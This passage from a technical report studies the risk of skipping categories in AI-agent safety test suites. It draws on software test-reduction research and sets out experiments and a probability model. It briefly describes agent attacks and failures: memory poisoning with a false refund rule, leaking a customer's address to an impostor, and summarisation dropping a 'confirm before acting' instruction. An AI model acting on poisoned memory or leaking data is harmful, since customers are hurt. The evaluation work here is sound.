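Memory is the easiest category to misjudge, because an agent without persistent memory still has to keep track of the current chat. Li and colleagues describe a failure that can happen without an attacker. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software may summarise the earlier part and drop a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". If the retailer's system shortens long chats this way, its agent could process a refund without checking with the customer. The suite should test for this even though the agent keeps nothing once the chat ends.

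The voice category depends least on its feature, because the evaluator can type out most of the recordings.

The evaluator can therefore keep the applicability rule but, as telecoms laboratories do, list the required features for each test, including its scoring rule. Someone has to read the tests once to make these lists, but the rule is then as quick to apply as before.

### Switching features on and off

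None of these studies switched individual features on and off across a complete safety suite. Doing so would show which failures depend on which features. Abal and colleagues considered a practical way to choose the settings, which is to start with every feature on and then switch off one at a time. This would have found 94 of their 98 bugs, while testing only with everything on would have found 49.

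For an agent like the retailer's, researchers could build a version with code execution, web browsing, persistent memory and voice, then test six configurations:

| Configuration | Code execution | Web browsing | Persistent memory | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On | On |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | On | On | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | Off | Off |

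Comparing the first configuration with each of the next four shows the effect of removing one feature. The last is the agent that the retailer uses. For any two features, the six configurations include every on/off combination, but they can't separate all the effects of those combinations.

The researchers would run all ten categories in every configuration, using typed versions of the voice tests and pasted versions of the web tests where possible. They would record completed harm, attempted harm and false claims separately. Running 1,000 tests five times in each configuration would take 30,000 attempts and cost about $13,500, at 45 cents per attempt. Testing all 16 possible combinations would take 80,000 attempts and cost about $36,000.

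Each category would have 500 attempts per configuration. If about 10% of attempts failed and the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two configurations would be roughly 3.7 percentage points. With that margin, the researchers could detect an effect as large as the 5.7-point average that Takehi and colleagues found, but probably not the 2.3-point increase they measured for GPT-5.4. Testing four features across ten categories would also require 40 comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers would have to repeat any surprising result.

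Two extra configurations would help explain the results. One would replace the code interpreter with a harmless dummy tool, to show whether any extra tool has the same effect. The other would show the agent a description of the interpreter while software blocked every call to it. This would test whether removing a tool's description matters as well as blocking its use.

To decide which tests to skip, evaluators would most need to know whether the agent fails a category's tests when the feature linked to that category is off. If the agent never failed the code-execution tests without an interpreter, across several models and many attempts, evaluators would have good evidence for skipping them. A confirmed failure would show that the applicability rule should have kept that test.

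## How many faults do reduced test suites miss?

An evaluator who can't show that every test in a category depends on a missing feature needs some idea of how risky it is to skip that category. The longest record of such risks comes from conventional software. Since the 1990s, researchers have removed tests from suites that find known faults and counted the faults that the smaller suites still find. The share of faults missed, called the fault-detection loss, has ranged from almost nothing to more than half.

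Most of this research concerns test-suite reduction, in which a tester removes tests that seem to duplicate others. Testers usually judge this by coverage, a record of which parts of the program each test runs. Suppose a refund program should approve requests of up to £50, but a programmer has written "less than £50" by mistake. The suite has three tests:

| Refund requested | Required result | Actual result |
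|---|---|---|
| £20 | Approve | Approve |
| £80 | Reject | Reject |
| £50 | Approve | Reject |

The first two tests run both the code for approvals and the code for rejections. The third adds no coverage, so a tester might remove it as redundant, even though it is the only one that reveals the fault.

### Studies with planted faults

Wong, Horgan and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of test set minimization on fault detection effectiveness*, found that reducing test suites caused little or no loss in fault detection. They planted one fault in each copy of common Unix programs written in C, then generated many random suites and reduced each to a minimal set with the same coverage. They concluded that a suite's coverage matters more than its size.

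A similar experiment in *Empirical studies of test‐suite reduction* (Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues, 2002) gave a very different result. It used seven C programs of 138 to 516 lines, also with planted faults. In many cases the reduced suite missed more than half of the faults that the full suite found, and in some it missed all of them.

Heimdahl and George also studied this question in *Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests*, using a model of the software that guides an aircraft's pitch and roll. A tool generated a separate test for each item it had to cover, so the tests overlapped a lot. The researchers made 100 faulty versions of the model, each with one fault based on the kinds of mistake its developers had made. They reduced each suite by going through its tests in random order and keeping only those that added coverage. They did this five times for each of six definitions of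 coverage.

With the definition that found the most faults, the suite shrank from 334 tests to an average of 32, and the number of faults it found fell from 72 to 67. With the definition that found the fewest, the suite shrank from 115 tests to 20, and the number of faults fell from 32 to 27. Heimdahl and George consider any such loss unacceptable in critical systems. They suggest that testers short of time should instead run the most promising tests first and stop when time runs out.

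Graves, Harrold and colleagues compared ways of choosing tests after a program changes in *An Empirical Study of Regression Test Selection Techniques*, using nine C programs. One method, minimization, picks the fewest tests that run all the changed code. It picked a single test in 84% of cases, and its suites found a median of 16% of the faults that the full suite would have found. A random quarter of the tests found a median of 88%. Safe selection found every fault that the full suite could reveal, using a median of 60% of the tests.

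Random choice did well because several tests usually revealed the same fault. A random 50 tests from a suite of 200 will miss a fault only about 10% of the time if eight tests in the suite reveal it, but 75% of the time if just one does.

Later studies used larger programs and tests that developers had written for their own use. *An Empirical Study of JUnit Test-Suite Reduction*, by Zhang, Marinov and colleagues, covered 19 versions of four Java programs, the largest with about 80,000 lines. It used both faults planted by hand and mutants, which are small changes that a tool makes to the code. The four reduction algorithms it compared gave almost the same results. *Balancing Trade-Offs in Test-Suite Reduction*, by Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2014), used mutants to study 18 projects with a total of 261,235 tests.

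### Why the results conflict

It would be natural to expect larger cuts to cause larger losses, but the later studies show only a weak pattern:

| Study | Tests removed | Faults lost |
|---|---|---|
| Heimdahl and George | 82% to 94% | 7% to 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, planted faults | 12% to 66% | 0% to 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, mutants | 12% to 66% | 1.5% to 5.3% |
| Shi and colleagues (2014), mutants | 63% on average | Up to 20.5% |

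Heimdahl and George removed more than 80% of the tests but lost far fewer faults than Rothermel and colleagues often did. They suggest that part of the difference may come from their definitions of coverage, most of which were stricter. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. When they required the reduced suite to run all the same statements as the full suite, rather than just the same methods (larger blocks of code), the average loss of planted faults fell from 9.3% to 2.4%. The stricter rule also removed fewer tests, 29% compared with 44%.

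The way people built the suites may matter too. Zhang and colleagues point out that Rothermel and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of tests for very small programs, while developers wrote the Java tests gradually as they worked. Many tests in a large suite for a small program must run the same few lines with different inputs. They look redundant by coverage, as the £50 refund did, but each input may reveal a different fault.

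The choice of faults also affects the result. Graves and colleagues used the same seven small programs and describe how the programs' creators chose the faults. The creators discarded any fault that more than 350 tests found, as too easy, and any that fewer than three found, as too hard. Removing the easy faults probably made reduction look worse, since a reduced suite will nearly always still catch a fault that hundreds of tests reveal, while removing the hard ones probably made it look better. Andrews, Briand and colleagues question more broadly whether results from planted faults are representative.

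An average can also hide large differences between programs. One method that Zhang and colleagues tried lost 12% of the planted faults on average, but it lost none in ten of the 19 versions and a third in two others.

### Failures in real projects

Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, avoided planted faults altogether. They collected the records of 27,461 builds from 32 Java projects, where a build is one round of compiling and testing a program. Tests had failed in 1,478 of these builds. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the developers had reduced their suites earlier:

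1. They took an earlier build in which every test passed and reduced its suite.
2. They looked at each later build that failed and sorted the failing tests into those that the reduction would have removed, those it would have kept, and those that developers had added since.
3. They judged whether the remaining failures would have led developers to every fault that the full suite revealed.

They call the result the failed-build detection loss:

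loss = (failed builds in which the reduced suite misses a fault ÷ all failed builds) × 100%.

The third step is the hardest. One of the projects, a web framework called VRaptor, shows why. Reduction would have kept 334 of its 753 tests. In one later build, only one test failed, and reduction would have removed it, so the developers would have seen no sign of a problem. In another build, nine tests failed, and reduction would have removed eight. But all nine failures came from a single mistake in how the program read its text-encoding setting, which developers fixed by changing one line, so the remaining test would have been enough to reveal it.

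The researchers couldn't examine every build by hand, so they calculated the loss under four assumptions about which failures share a cause. Java developers group related code into classes, and classes into packages, so failures in the same class are more likely to share a cause than failures in different packages. The table gives the average loss across projects for two kinds of reduction. One keeps enough tests to run the same code, and the other keeps enough to detect the same mutants.

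| Assumption about failures in one build | Loss when reducing by code coverage | Loss when reducing by mutants |
|---|---|---|
| All share one cause | 26.1% | 12.1% |
| Those in the same package share a cause | 27.4% | 13.2% |
| Those in the same class share a cause | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| Each has its own cause | 52.2% | 35.5% |

These figures exclude builds in which only newly added tests failed, since reduction couldn't have removed those tests. The first kind of reduction kept an average of 52% of the tests, and the second kept 61%.

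The 52.2% is the share of failed builds in which the reduced suite misses at least one fault, not the share of faults missed. Under this strictest assumption, a build counts as a miss even if the reduced suite finds eight faults out of nine. Under the most lenient assumption, a build counts as a miss only if no failing test remains, so the developers would have seen no failing tests in 26.1% of the failed builds. For VRaptor, the loss is 2.2% under the first three assumptions but 75.2% under the fourth.

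Even a large loss might be tolerable if developers could predict it and weigh it against the time saved. Shi and colleagues tested how well the loss was predicted by the two measures researchers normally use, the share of tests kept and the share of mutants lost at the time of reduction. They fitted a straight line to each and calculated R², the share of the variation in the loss that the line accounts for. They wanted at least 0.7. For reduction by code coverage, the best results were 0.45 for the share of tests kept and 0.25 for the share of mutants lost. The suites lost only 2.7% of mutants on average when they were reduced, which would have given developers little warning of the loss that followed.

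The loss on past failed builds was a better predictor of the loss on future ones, with an R² of up to 0.57, but still not a good enough one. Over time, the loss on real failures rose in 11 projects, fell in nine and stayed level in eight. By contrast, Shi and colleagues had found in 2014 that the loss of mutants stayed nearly constant as projects developed, which suggested that one early measurement would be enough.

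A few of the recorded failures may have come from flaky tests. Developers who had reduced their suites might also have written different tests afterwards, perhaps replacing some of those they had removed.

Many of the tests in these projects never failed. Keeping only the tests that later failed would have cut the suites to about 20% of their original size, on average, without missing any faults. To make that cut, a developer would have needed to know in advance which tests would fail.

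### What carries over to AI safety suites

The percentages above are not estimates for AI safety suites. A tester who reduces a suite keeps other tests of the same code, but an evaluator who skips a whole category may have no other tests that cover it, and may miss every failure in that category if the applicability rule is wrong.

Overlap between tests helps random samples catch faults, but it doesn't help when every test that reveals a fault is skipped. Suppose the retailer's agent would accept a false refund rule, and only eight of the suite's 1,000 tests reveal this, all in the memory-poisoning category. A random sample of 600 tests would miss all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The pruned run also has 600 tests, but it is certain to miss all eight because it skips that category.

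Zhang and colleagues tried removing tests in groups, treating each Java test class as one group. Reduction removed only 17% of the groups on average, compared with 55% of the tests when it could remove them individually. It could remove a group only if the remaining groups covered everything that group covered, which an evaluator who prunes tests by declared features doesn't check.

This research also offers some support for pruning. In *Comparing and Combining Test-Suite Reduction and Regression Test Selection*, Shi, Yung and colleagues compared removing redundant tests with selecting the tests that a code change could affect, across 17 Java projects. Selection ran fewer tests, by an average of 40 percentage points, and a safe selection lost no ability to detect faults related to the change. Selecting from an already reduced suite saved another five points but lost some of that ability.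 Ruland and Lochau likewise found that reduction almost always made later selection less effective in C programs.

So irrelevance can be a better reason than redundancy for skipping a test. Pruning also skips tests because they seem irrelevant, but usually on weaker evidence than safe selection requires.

The same researchers warn against using one measure both to choose the tests and to judge the choice. If a tester reduces a suite by coverage, it will always score perfectly on coverage. Similarly, an evaluator who checks a pruned suite against the declared profile will find every category the profile requires, even if the profile is wrong. To learn anything about the faults that the pruned suite misses, the evaluator needs results from tests that the rule would have skipped.

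Matching failures to causes is also a problem when testing AI systems. Suppose the retailer's agent gives a customer's address to someone claiming to be her husband. A data leakage test reveals this, and eight of the skipped voice tests would reveal it too if someone typed them out. If the developer responds by making the agent verify every caller's identity, that may fix all nine failures, in which case skipping the voice tests did no harm. If the developer only adds an instruction about husbands, the agent might still give the address to someone claiming to be her sister or neighbour. The harm from skipping tests therefore depends partly on how broadly developers fix the failures they find.

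### A simple model of missed failures

A rough model can show how errors in the declared profile and in the applicability rule combine. Say that a category "fails" if the agent would fail at least one of its tests. For a category that the evaluator skips, let

- e be the chance that the agent has the required feature although the profile says it doesn't,
- a be the chance that the category fails when the agent has the feature, and
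- b be the chance that the category fails when the agent doesn't.

Then

chance that the skip hides a failing category = e × a + (1 − e) × b.

Suppose that profiles miss a feature 5% of the time, that a category fails 30% of the time with the feature, and that it fails 2% of the time without it. These inputs are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI agents. They give

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.015 + 0.019 = 3.4%.

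The retailer's evaluator skips four categories. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one of them hides a failure is

1 − (1 − 0.034)⁴ ≈ 13%.

In 1,000 evaluations like the retailer's, about 130 would skip at least one category that the agent would fail. More than half of the 3.4% comes from agents whose profiles are correct. Each false declaration is much more dangerous than a correct one, but correct declarations are so much more common that their 2% failure rate produces more failures overall.

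Whether a 13% chance of hiding a failure is acceptable depends on how serious the hidden failures are. In the earlier cost example, skipping the 400 tests was worthwhile only if the chance of missing a $50,000 failure was below 0.36%. At 13%, skipping would be worthwhile only if at most about one in 36 of the cases with hidden failures involved one that expensive.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

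| Inputs | One skip | Four skips |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Profiles miss the feature 10% of the time | 4.8% | 17.9% |
| Category fails 60% of the time with the feature | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| Category fails 4% of the time without the feature | 5.3% | 19.6% |
| Profiles never miss the feature | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Category never fails without the feature | 1.5% | 5.9% |

Doubling b, the failure rate without the feature, has the largest effect. The difference is clearer for equal changes. Adding one percentage point to b raises the risk of a single skip by 0.95 points, compared with 0.28 points for e and 0.05 points for a.

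The ranking could change with other inputs. Unenforced declarations may well be wrong more than 5% of the time, given how many skill authors left tools off their lists. If profiles missed a feature 30% of the time, each skip would have a 10.4% chance of hiding a failing category, and nearly nine-tenths of that risk would come from false declarations. If software reliably blocked the feature, e would be close to zero and almost all the remaining risk would come from b.

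The value of b probably also varies widely between categories. It should be zero for code-execution tests that score only the damage done by a script, but it could be nearly as high as a for voice tests that work equally well in writing. If a and b were both 30% for the voice category, skipping it would hide a failing category 30% of the time, however accurate the profile was. If the other three categories kept their 3.4% risk, the chance of hiding at least one failing category would rise from 13% to 37%. The retailer's evaluator would then gain more by typing out the voice tests than by auditing the profile again.

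The four skips may not be independent either. In an extreme case, a single omission from the profile would mean that the agent had all four features it was thought to lack. The chance of hiding at least one failing category would then fall slightly, to about 11%, but the missed failures would come in groups. In the 5% of cases where the profile was wrong, the evaluator would miss an average of 1.2 failing categories. The average across all evaluations would not change.

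The model also gives every failing category the same weight. An agent that fails one of 100 memory tests once in 20 runs counts the same as one that fails all 100 in every run, and a wrong delivery date counts the same as a deleted database. An evaluator could run the calculation separately for severe failures, using lower values of a and b.

### How researchers could measure the inputs

Researchers would estimate e by auditing profiles as described earlier, but counting only the features that developers declared absent. An error rate for all entries would include features wrongly declared present, which don't cause missed tests. If the true rate were about 5%, an audit of roughly 460 independent "No" answers would estimate it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

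Evaluators already have some evidence about *a*, because they run these categories on agents that declare the feature. Those results may be too optimistic for agents that have the feature but don't declare it. For example, developers who know that their agent can run code may have added safeguards that developers who don't know had no reason to add. A better study would run the skipped tests on agents in which auditors had found an undeclared feature.

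To measure b, researchers would run the skipped categories on agents confirmed to have the feature missing or blocked. This requires more testing than the other measurement because failures should be rare. If the true rate were 2%, they would need about 750 results, each from one category on one agent, to estimate it to within one percentage point. They would also need a separate estimate for each category, since an overall average would hide a problem like the one with the voice tests. The experiment that switches features on and off would help to explain these failures, but it couldn't show how common they are because it uses versions of a single agent.

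Researchers could also measure the overall risk directly by copying the method Shi and colleagues used on failed builds. They would need records of full runs from many agents and the profile each developer had declared beforehand. They could then apply the rule to each profile, find the categories it would have skipped, and count how many of those the agent failed. If agents failed 34 out of 1,000 such categories, the estimate would be 3.4%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points if the skips were independent. An evaluator who normally skips categories could build similar records by running a random one in 20 of them in full.
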